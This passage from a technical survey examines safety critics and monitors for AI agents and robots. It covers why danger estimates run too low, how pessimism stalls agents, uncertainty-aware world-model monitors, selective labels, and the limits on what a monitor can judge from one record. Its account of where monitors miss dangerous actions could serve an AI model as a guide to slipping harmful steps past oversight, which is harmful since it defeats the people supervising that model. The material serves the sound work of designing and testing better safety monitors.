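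Whether a monitor has this bias depends on how its critic is trained and used. Recovery RL trains its recovery policy to make $\hat Q$ as small as possible, which amounts to taking a minimum. Constrained reinforcement learning does the same when the agent is over its cost limit, because training then pushes the estimated cost down. A critic that only evaluates a fixed backup policy, as in SAILR, has no minimum in its training target, so it should largely avoid this bias.

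Choosing the action with the lowest danger estimate at run time can also make estimates too optimistic. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) sample up to 100 candidate actions and execute the one with the lowest estimated danger. If the 100 errors were independent and the candidates equally dangerous, the chosen action's estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low. Similar actions have similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but the estimate is still likely to be too low.

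### How the error spreads, and why old data makes it worse

Bootstrapping trains a critic on its own estimates from one step later, so the bias in those estimates spreads back to earlier states along with the failure signal.

Suppose a corridor leads to the choice between the five movements, and the robot has five equally dangerous options at every step. The noise is now only 0.01 and is independent at each step. Each step back from the final choice then lowers the estimate by about 0.012, on top of the discount. With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate reaches zero 16 steps before the final choice, although the exact discounted value at that point is 0.17. This is close to a worst case, because the options tie at every step, but it shows that a small bias per step can add up until the estimate misses a real danger.

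Gao and colleagues point out that during training, the agent chooses high-reward actions whose danger is underestimated, because they look safe, and that these low estimates then become targets for the estimates of other actions.

Training on old data makes the critic's estimates noisier. Off-policy methods reuse experience collected by earlier versions of the agent, which saves a lot of trial and error. But the critic must then estimate the danger of actions that the current agent would take but that rarely appear in the old data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch increases the errors and therefore the underestimation of danger. In the five-movement example, doubling the noise doubles the bias.

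Wu and colleagues also explain why errors in cost estimates matter more than errors in reward estimates. An agent can often improve with badly wrong reward estimates, as long as the estimates rank the actions correctly. But training compares the cost estimate with an absolute limit, so its size matters too. Their type of method trains the agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It raises the weight $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the estimate is 20. Training then lowers $\lambda$ when it should raise it. A monitor that compares its danger estimates with an absolute threshold has the same weakness.

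### Distortion by discounting

Discounting lowers even an exact estimate, as the earlier example with $\gamma=0.9$ showed. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps has a value of $0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$, and more data can't correct this. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes that the discounted risk can never exceed the true risk, so discounting can only make estimates more optimistic.

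The two effects add up. If all five of the robot's movements are certain to lead to failure in 200 steps, and the noise is 0.1, the lowest danger estimate averages about 0.02. A monitor with a threshold of 0.10 would usually allow that movement.

Increasing $\gamma$ to 0.999 raises the exact value to 0.82, but gives errors ten times as long to accumulate. Builders can at least set the discount factor for danger separately. The critic in *MESA* (2021), a method for adapting safely to new conditions, has its own discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. The 2011 paper suggests keeping two risk estimates for every state, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking whether the risk is over the limit.

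Discounting does little harm if failure comes soon after it becomes unavoidable. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it always comes within a fixed number of steps. If that number is 10 and $\gamma=0.99$, a state from which failure is unavoidable never has an exact value below 0.90, and a builder can set the threshold accordingly. The assumption suits a skidding car but not a coding agent that publishes a password, since somebody may misuse the password months later.

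It is hard to tell how much discounting contributes to failures in practice. *Planning or Learning* (2026), on maintenance scheduling, compared a DQN agent (one that learns action values with a neural network) with an agent trained by another method. The DQN agent had lower total costs but let more bearings fail. The paper suggests that failures lay so far beyond the agent's horizon that it placed almost no value on preventing them. Yet raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 barely changed the agent's behavior. Either the failures were too distant even for the longer horizon, or the agent let bearings fail for some other reason.

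### Measured underestimation

To check for optimism, Gao and colleagues trained agents with two standard constrained methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared the critic's estimates for various states with the true discounted costs, which they computed by averaging over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training, in several simulated environments. (Gao and colleagues plot the errors but do not tabulate them.)

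In the wider tests, point and car robots had to reach goals among hazards or drive in circles without leaving a boundary, and simulated runners had to stay under a speed limit. CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 with the car robot in the goal task, and PID Lagrangian exceeded it with two of the runners.

Wu and colleagues examined SAC-Lag, an off-policy method, using 100 episodes to approximate the true cost. They found that it severely underestimated the cost and complied poorly with the limit. This doesn't prove that the underestimation caused the poor compliance, but another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. Their own method adds a safety margin to the cost estimate. When they set the margin to zero and left the rest unchanged, violations rose significantly. On two tasks where a robot must press the right button among obstacles, the agent never settled within the limit.

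In all these experiments, the critic guided the agent's training and did not block individual actions. If a monitor used the same critics with an absolute threshold, the same errors would cause it to miss dangerous actions.

### Adding cost near remembered failures

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and makes the critic treat similar states as costly. The added cost is

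$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}$$

where the sum runs over the ten stored states nearest to the current one, $l_i$ is the distance to each, and $\xi=0.001$. Ten remembered failures at a distance of 0.1 give an added cost of about 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give about 0.10. (MICE then rescales these values.) The critic's training target becomes

$$c+\beta c^I+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s',a')\right]$$

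The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic has been underestimating and falls when it has been overestimating.

With this addition, the estimates moved close to the true costs. MICE had far fewer violations than the comparison methods at similar reward, and none during training on the speed-limited runners. Where the cost is added seems to matter more than how much is added. When Gao and colleagues replaced the added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agent earned less reward, and the constant 5 led to more violations than the constant 3. A constant raises the estimated cost of every state equally, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

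MICE needs failures to remember, so it can't help with a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet, although Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data where failures are too expensive. Searching the memory also takes time. Adjusting $\beta$ requires the true cost, which MICE has to approximate from the agent's own runs. The formula for $\beta$ also contains a factor $\gamma^n$, where $n$ counts the updates, so the added cost fades as training continues. The proof that the critic converges to the true costs depends on this fading, and it covers only problems small enough for a table to hold every value.

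### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the critic pessimistic about actions that the agent likes but the data rarely contain. They add a term to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\right]$$

Training minimises this sum. The first part lowers the danger estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions the current policy $\pi$ would choose. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects.

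The effect on a single action follows from setting the derivative to zero. If the critic could choose each value freely, it would end up at

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\text{target}+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $p(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the data in that state. Take $\alpha=0.05$. If the agent now chooses an action 40% of the time and it makes up 10% of the data, its estimate goes up by 0.15. With the two shares reversed, the estimate goes *down* by about 0.04. So this critic is pessimistic on average over the agent's choices, but it can be optimistic about a particular action. That is worth knowing for a monitor, which has to judge actions one at a time. Where the agent and the data agree, the shift is zero and the ordinary noise remains.

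In five simulated tasks, the conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. In one task, a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, and in another, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. A comparison method that used an ensemble of critics also reached almost no failures, but took longer to do so.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues observed quite a few failures even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training and the agent has to fail a few times before the critic has any failures to learn from. The average failure rate fell below the permitted rate after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits also made the agent learn its task more slowly.

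Their threshold for single actions is $1-\gamma$ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the rate in the previous round of training. This is very strict: with $\gamma=0.99$, a permitted rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. But if the previous rate was above the permitted one, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The agent then executes the candidate with the lowest estimate, which brings back minimisation bias.

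### How blanket pessimism stalls the agent

A pessimistic critic can be useless even if it never underestimates danger. Suppose three movements have true dangers of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, and the critic estimates them at 0.82, 0.80 and 0.90. A monitor with a threshold of 0.25 blocks all three. The estimates also give the agent little help, because they are nearly equal and the safest movement no longer has the lowest one. The differences shrank because the critic overestimated most where the true danger was lowest. Adding the same margin to each true danger would have preserved them.

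In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) call this the main weakness of conservative critics. The inflated costs can outweigh the reward in regions that are already safe, and when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is high, the critic may mark nearly every action as unsafe. They measured the flattening by comparing the slopes of each critic's cost map with the true slopes in a task where a car robot must reach a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one.

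But of the three critics tested, the conservative one was best at separating hazardous from safe regions, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09 for the ordinary one. Slopes matter to an agent that learns from the critic, while a monitor that only blocks actions mainly needs this separation. A flat map may therefore harm such a monitor less than these results suggest.

### Pessimism only where the critic is uncertain

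Bethell and colleagues' Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) gives each training example its own amount of pessimism. It first computes a number $u$ that measures how weakly the other examples in the batch determine the critic's prediction for this one. The weight on the pessimistic part of the loss is then

$$\tilde u=\ln(1+u)\times\begin{cases}2 & \text{if the estimated cost is above the batch average}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

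For a well-determined, cheap example with $u=0.1$, the weight is about 0.10. For a poorly determined, costly one with $u=10$, it is about 4.8. (In the printed loss, the sign of the pessimistic term contradicts the description. Minimising it as printed would lower the estimates for untried actions, so anyone who implements it should check the sign.)

USC also includes a step to try to reduce the uncertainty itself. It gives the most uncertain examples invented costs, averaged from their nearest neighbours with low uncertainty. Without this step, the average training cost in the harder of two button tasks was 8.02 instead of 6.32. The averaging assumes that similar situations are similarly dangerous. That assumption would fail for `plan/` in the earlier deletion example, because the command's nearest neighbours are harmless deletions.

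On the cost map, USC reduced the slope error to 0.10. Bethell and colleagues also say that it reduces safety violations by about 40%, but that figure compares USC with an agent that had no safety mechanism. It comes from the easier button task, where the average cost fell from 9.50 to 6.02. In the same task, the ordinary critic reached 5.96 and the conservative one 5.57, so USC was slightly worse than both, and all of them were over the limit of 5.

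USC's advantage is clearer in whether the robot finished its task. After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each agent ten times:

| Agent | Easier button task: success | Cost | Harder button task: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Ordinary critic | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| USC | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

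The costs varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for USC in the easier task was 28.4), so the differences between the last two rows mean little. The robot with the ordinary critic often failed to reach the button, so its zeros are not a success. It also stalled more than the robot with the conservative critic, although nobody had made its critic pessimistic on purpose, so blanket pessimism can't be the whole explanation for stalling. Bethell and colleagues attribute the stalling to unreliable slopes in the ordinary critic, which would stall an agent whether the estimates were too high or too low.

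The extra computation doubled training time, from 6 hours to 12 in the easier goal task and from 10 to 20 in the harder one.

### Ensemble upper bounds, and errors that every member shares

Wu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several critics and measuring how much they disagree. The agent's training then uses an upper bound in place of a single estimate:

$$\hat Q^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,\hat Q_i(s,a)+k\cdot\text{std}_i\,\hat Q_i(s,a)$$

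The mean and standard deviation are taken over the critics. Wu and colleagues used four or six critics and set $k=0.5$ for nearly all tasks. If four critics had independent errors in the five-movement example, the expected minimum would rise from 0.08 to about 0.18 with $k=0.5$, and to about 0.21 with $k=1$. Part of this gain comes from averaging, which halves the noise before any margin is added.

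A larger $k$ generally led to lower costs but could reduce reward, since the agent must avoid everything the critics disagree about. Wu and colleagues counter this by changing the training objective to keep the agent near one good policy. The agent then collects more data there, so the critics agree more and the margin shrinks by itself.

They also tested the complete method on a real advertising platform, where it placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and could update its policy only once a week. In the fourth week, the violation rate, meaning the share of advertisers whose returns fell short of their targets, was still 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. The method also did better on total payments, which were more than twice those of the best alternative.

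A version that needs less computation trains only two critics and uses the higher of their estimates. If the critics' errors are independent, this raises the expected minimum in the five-movement example to 0.16, which is still below 0.2. If their errors are identical, the expected minimum stays at 0.08. Gao and colleagues tried the two-critic version on two of their navigation tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. They attribute the remainder to correlation between the networks, but the example suggests that some bias would remain even without correlation.

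Correlated errors are hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues' critics have the same design, learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. Their disagreement therefore reflects only errors that depend on those weights, not any that come from the data. Suppose four critics rate an action at 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, but its true danger is 0.5. Even with $k=2$, the upper bound is only 0.064.

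Something like this may have happened in one of Wu and colleagues' button tasks. Early in training, the upper bound fell below the true cost, which it was supposed to exceed. They explain that costs were rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. Critics trained on very few collisions can easily all produce low estimates of collision risk.

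## Where the monitor has no data or information to judge by

If all the critics share an error because their data never contradicted it, a different training loss can't correct it. The monitor needs data or information it doesn't have.

Coverage gaps arise in several ways, each with different signs. When the agent enters states unlike those in the training data, harm follows low danger estimates, and predictions of the next state have often started to go wrong before the harm occurs. When the monitor blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action was dangerous, so the logs don't show which blocks were false alarms. When the input lacks a decisive fact, actions that look identical to the monitor have different outcomes, and a more capable model does no better.

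### Unfamiliar states

Many recent robot monitors rely on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change those numbers. Builders can train the critic on crashes that the world model predicts instead of real ones. But these predictions may be badly wrong in situations that the world model's training data don't cover.

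*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of two regions. For one of these regions, the training data contain no examples of the car entering. When the world model predicts the result of driving into that region, its images show the car jumping to a safe place. A critic trained on such sequences learns that driving in is safe. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in world models that generate video, which often understate or leave out the severe outcomes of hazardous actions.

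Seo and colleagues' monitor, UNISafe, treats a step as a failure if the world model's prediction for it is unreliable. To measure reliability, they train five small networks (ten for the car) on the same data with different random starting weights. From the current latent state $z$ and the action $a$, each network predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty is

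$$u=H\big(\text{average of the distributions}\big)-\text{average of their } H$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, as they might for a bouncing ball, $u$ is zero. If each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, $u$ is large. So $u$ responds to missing data and ignores ordinary randomness.

The measure $u$ depends on the action as well as on the imagined result, which matters because an imagined car in a safe place looks normal. In one test with the car, the training data contained no failures. A monitor based on UNISafe's measure recognised 95% of the unsafe states, while one that checked only whether the imagined state looked familiar recognised 56%.

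The monitor then needs a limit $\epsilon$ on $u$. Nobody has examples of the unfamiliar steps it should catch, so Seo and colleagues used familiar runs held out of training and set the limit so that only a small, chosen share of those runs exceeds it. This controls false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar steps the monitor catches. When they raised $\epsilon$ by 0.3 in the car test, the monitor recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

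UNISafe combines the limit with a margin $\ell(z)$, which a classifier learns from labelled failures and which is negative in a failure state:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The combined margin is negative if the robot has failed in a known way or if the prediction is too uncertain. Apart from discounting, the monitor's value function is

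$$V(z)=\min\{\tilde\ell,\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

which is the smallest margin that the robot will reach if it always takes the best action from now on. (High values mean safety here, as in Sue and colleagues' filter.) A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid a known failure or an unfamiliar step. The monitor intervenes when the value of the predicted next state is too low, and the backup policy takes the action with the highest value, which also leads the robot back towards situations that the data cover.

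In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The world model had learned from 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe. Seo and colleagues tried each monitor from 1,000 starting positions:

| Monitor | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model, no uncertainty measure | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
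| Conservative critic, no world model | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unmonitored arm, but one attempt in five still failed. It also intervened about five times as often as the monitor without an uncertainty measure. A cruder uncertainty measure, which counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty, led to slightly fewer failures, but the arm often ran out of time. Training a critic with a conservative loss, as in the previous section, helped less than the plain world model did.

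Seo and colleagues also built a real version with a Jenga tower, using 720 recorded runs, 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, with a monitor active. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the monitor without an uncertainty measure (the paper shows the rates only in a chart).

### Networks that agree on a wrong prediction

UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing wherever the world model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows a case where they agree on a wrong prediction. A simulated car enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training runs. The image and the steering command both resemble the training data, so all the networks predict the speed from training. UNISafe's uncertainty stays below its limit until the car crashes.

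*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in a driving simulator. The world model's imagination lost track of obstacles, and disagreement between networks was no better than chance at flagging them (an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing). Cao and Bansal also tested a check that compares the critic's estimate with its training target, but this too failed to respond to the slippery zone. The estimate and the target came from the same wrong model, so they could agree while both being wrong about the car.

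Cao and Bansal use the prediction error itself. At each step, the monitor compares the latent state that the world model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the one that it infers from the new camera image, $z_t$. It collects the distances $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$ and sets a radius $q$ that most recent errors stay within. (A method called adaptive conformal inference widens the radius after errors that exceed it.) The monitor then searches all latent states within that radius of its next prediction and uses the lowest value it finds:

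$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q} V(z)$$

For example, suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.40, which falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the monitor intervenes at 0.15 or below. If recent errors were about 0.5, the lowest value within that distance is 0.30, so the monitor allows the action. If errors rise to 1.5, the lowest value is 0.10 and the backup takes over. On the slippery surface, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the monitor steered it away in time. A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to any real situation. At the start of a run, when the monitor has few error measurements, it uses the full capped radius.

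The larger simulated task was to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an ordinary, imperfect world model, Cao and Bansal's monitor had the fewest failures and finished about as many attempts as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the world model worse by changing the time step between predictions or by feeding it old images. With the worse model, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often didn't finish because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's monitor had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the two monitors that used neither disagreement nor prediction error.

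Cao and Bansal tested monitors on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. For each condition, they replayed 20 throws that had originally missed and counted how many each monitor rescued. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, both their method and UNISafe rescued many of the throws. When the images were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the best of the other monitors rescued half as many throws as theirs. The paper gives the remaining rates only in charts, so these results are better evidence for how the monitors rank than for the size of the benefit.

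The formal guarantee is weak. It limits the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius, but with the settings for the vase task, that limit is 47% in a run of 100 steps. It also covers prediction errors, not failures. The more practical limitation is that the method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the first surprising step is also the one that breaks the vase, the monitor reacts too late. UNISafe can reject an unfamiliar step before the robot takes it, so it seems sensible to run both checks when there is enough computing time.

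### Blocked actions and outcomes that nobody sees

Even in familiar situations, a monitor in use gradually distorts its own data, because it records what happened after the actions it allowed but can't record what the blocked actions would have caused. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. The usual example is bail, where a court finds out whether the people it released went on to commit crimes, but not whether the people it detained would have.

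Suppose a monitor for coding agents has a threshold of 0.10 and reviews 10,000 actions of three kinds:

| Action | Number | Estimate | True danger | Decision | Harm recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | 8,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | pass | 80 cases |
| Overwrite a settings file | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.15 | pass | 150 cases |
| Delete a downloaded dataset | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.03 | block | none |

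The developers retrain the monitor on this log. The 150 cases of damaged settings correct the second estimate to 0.15, and the monitor starts blocking those actions. The third estimate stays wrong because the log contains no deletions that went well, although about 970 of the 1,000 blocked deletions would have been harmless. The retrained monitor still looks well calibrated, because the developers can only check it on actions it allowed. Now that it blocks changes to settings files, the log will also never record whether a later software update makes those changes safe.

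If the developers fill the gap in the data by labelling every blocked action as harmful, they make the problem worse. The monitor is then trained on its own mistakes, and its danger estimate for deletions rises towards 1.

Random errors also make the monitor too pessimistic. Take 1,000 actions with a true danger of 0.08, and suppose that noise puts half of the estimates at 0.04 and half at 0.12. The monitor passes the first half, and 40 of those 500 actions cause harm, so retraining raises all 500 estimates to 0.08. The monitor blocks the other half, so their estimates stay at 0.12. The average estimate was right before retraining and is now 0.10. A model that recognised all 1,000 as the same kind of action could apply the correction to the blocked half too, but it probably wouldn't have rated them so differently to begin with. Using the monitor creates this pessimism, even if its original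 training made it optimistic.

One remedy is to carry out the blocked action in a simulation. For a coding agent, that could mean deleting the dataset in a copy of the project and running the tests. The developers then see the outcome without risking the original. But a simulation reveals only the harm it can represent. The tests may pass even though a colleague needs the dataset next month, just as the imagined car never crashed in the region its world model didn't cover.

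Human reviewers can also judge a sample of the blocked actions. If they look at 100 of the 1,000 deletions and consider 97 harmless, the estimated danger is 3%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that 0.30 is far too high. However, the reviewers are giving opinions rather than observing outcomes, and if they see only what the monitor saw, they may make the same mistake. They should at least be able to look up whether another copy exists. Mixing in allowed actions and hiding the monitor's decision also helps keep reviewers from simply agreeing with it.

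Random audits provide real outcomes by allowing a small random share of the actions that the system would otherwise block, after saving a snapshot that can undo them. With a share of 2%, the system would carry out 20 of the 1,000 deletions. If the true danger is 3%, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 causes harm, so the sample is too small to measure the danger accurately. But seeing at most one harmful case would be enough to reject the old estimate of 30%, because the chance of that result would be below 1% if the estimate were right. When the developers retrain, they should count each audited outcome 50 times, because it represents 50 blocked actions.

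The actions to audit have to be chosen at random. If a person picks the ones that look safest, the audit measures only those. Audits are acceptable only where someone can reverse the harm. Restoring a dataset from a snapshot is easy, but nobody can withdraw a password after an agent has published it. For irreversible actions like this, the developers have to rely on simulation and review.

### Learning before use and learning during use

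The same problem is worse for a new critic, because it has little data on failures of any kind. The builder can let it learn while the agent is working, or train it beforehand in a setting where failures do little harm.

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), by Srinivasan and colleagues, is an early example of the second approach. In the first phase, the agent practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as one in simulation or at low speed. The critic already filters the agent's actions in the runs it learns from. The agent deliberately picks actions that the critic rates just below the threshold, so the data are most plentiful where the decision is hardest. This also limits the selective-labels problem, because slightly wrong estimates near the threshold are soon checked against real outcomes. In the second phase, the agent learns a harder task while the critic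 from the first phase blocks its riskier actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested three such transfers, all in simulation. In a navigation task with lava pits on both sides of a narrow bridge, the agent fell in 1% of the time while learning the new task. A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and roughly three times as often without the critic. A robot hand first learned small rotations of a cube and then larger ones. With the critic, it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but an agent without a critic became better at the task, so the critic was probably too cautious there.

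The safety proof for SQRL assumes that the first phase covers every state and action the agent meets in the second, and that the critic is exact on everything it has experienced. A faster robot will reach some postures that a slower one never does, so the coverage assumption can hold only approximately in these experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues identify queries about unfamiliar situations as a problem for later work, and UNISafe takes up that problem.

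Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, compared the two approaches directly. Their agent chooses between options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. Hand-written rules give the probability $p(s,a)$ that a single step is safe, and the critic learns the probability that the whole option $o$ is safe:

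$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[p(s,a)\big(\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in the next state. If each of 20 steps is 99% safe, the option is about 82% safe. Options have a maximum length, so the critic needs no discount factor and avoids the distortion that discounting causes.

The monitor multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1, rather than blocking options outright. If the agent is equally likely to choose either of two options, and their safety estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, their final probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.1. But if a new critic rates both at 0.5, the rescaling cancels the estimates and the agent behaves as if it had no monitor. An online critic therefore gives almost no protection until it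 has learned to rate safer options higher than more dangerous ones.

Ascari and colleagues used two simulated city maps. On the larger map, pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours and a military zone is always forbidden. On the smaller map, at each step the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its last action, like a car that fails to brake. The table shows the reduction in total violations during training, averaged over ten runs.

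| Comparison | Pretrained critic | Online critic |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller map, against training with a cost penalty | 99% | 80% |
| Smaller map, against a monitor that checks one step ahead | 98% | 75% |
| Larger map, against training with a cost penalty | almost no violations | 83% |

An 80% reduction leaves about twenty times as many violations as a 99% reduction. When Ascari and colleagues tuned the cost-penalty method, it had about 77 violations per run on the smaller map and 773 on the larger one. If the final runs were similar, the online critic had about 15 violations per run on the smaller map and 130 on the larger one.

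This comparison favours pretraining somewhat. The paper doesn't count violations during the pretraining phase, which is fair only if that phase takes place in a simulator. The pretrained critic was also used on the same map it had learned from, so it faced no unfamiliar conditions. The falls of SQRL's robot at a new speed better show what happens when conditions change. The rules and sensors were free of errors too, which no builder can count on outside a simulator.

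### Judging a step before the outcome is known

An intervening monitor must decide before the action takes effect, so it never has the most useful evidence, the action's outcome. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models rely on such evidence when they check reasoning. Three leading models wrote 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models then identified the first false step, if any, in each solution. Eight language models acted as monitors and judged whether each solution contained an error.

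The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 63.7% when they read whole solutions and 61.4% when they read one step at a time, with all later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing gives 50%. When they read one step at a time, the monitors missed 42.2% of faulty solutions, up from 38.3%, and located the first false step in 19.6% of them, down from 26.1%.

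These drops are small, and hiding the later steps is only one possible cause. In the stepwise test, the monitors also made many decisions per solution, and a single flag counted against the whole solution. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step would flag 46% of sound 12-step solutions. Results in the stepwise test varied widely, with the best monitor passing 96.7% of the sound solutions and the worst passing 17.8%.

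Knowing the outcome made a much larger difference. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the monitors the correct final answer along with the whole solution, balanced accuracy rose to 79.6%. They passed more of the sound solutions, but they caught more errors only in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with faulty reasoning and a correct answer, they showed no improvement. In a further test, seven monitors received a solution's own wrong answer, labelled as known to be correct, and flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the faulty solutions than with the true answer. They were mostly comparing answers. A developer who tests a monitor on finished runs, with the result in view, will therefore overestimate how well it can judge an action in advance. (The errors here were honest mistakes in physics, so the figures may differ for harmful actions.)

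### What a single record can reveal

Sometimes the record of a run doesn't show whether the run was harmful. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes an assistant that serves several customers. A customer asks for their stored delivery address, and the assistant replies with an address. The reply is a leak if the address belongs to another customer, but the monitor can't tell from the record whose address it is.

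Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records when all is well and $P_1$ the distribution when there is a violation. The total variation distance $\text{TV}(P_0,P_1)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of records. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every monitor that reads one record,

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\ \le\ \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

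If $A$ is the set of records that the monitor approves, the monitor's balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12[P_0(A)+1-P_1(A)]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12[P_0(A)-P_1(A)]$. By definition, $P_0(A)-P_1(A)$ can't exceed the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$, so the balanced accuracy is at most $\tfrac12$ plus half that distance.

This bound applies to the deletion of `plan/`. Suppose the runs before harmful and harmless deletions look the same, except that in 20% of the harmful cases the user has mentioned that no other copy exists. The distance is then 0.2, and no monitor, however capable, can exceed a balanced accuracy of 60%. An estimate of 0.04 may be perfectly calibrated, if 4% of the deletions that look like this one destroy the only copy.

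Xu tested nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on leaks with a known distance. At a distance of 0, where no monitor can beat chance, all nine performed at chance. At a distance of 1, each leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program detected every leak, but the models averaged only 60.9%. One added sentence, telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, raised seven models' average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence had no effect at a distance of 0, so a builder can use this comparison to tell whether a monitor lacks information or fails to use it. Newer models may well use visible clues better, but the limit at a distance of 0 applies to them too.

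To get past that limit, the monitor needs more input. Xu ran each request a second time with the other customers' data changed. If the reply also changed, it depended on data it should not have used.

| What the monitor receives | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run only imagined) |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

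Asking the models to imagine the second run didn't help, because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. Longer records didn't help either, as accuracy on a single record stayed at chance from 2 to 64 turns. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the reply, they did so in only 12.6% of the undecidable cases, so a builder can't rely on the monitor to report that its input is insufficient.

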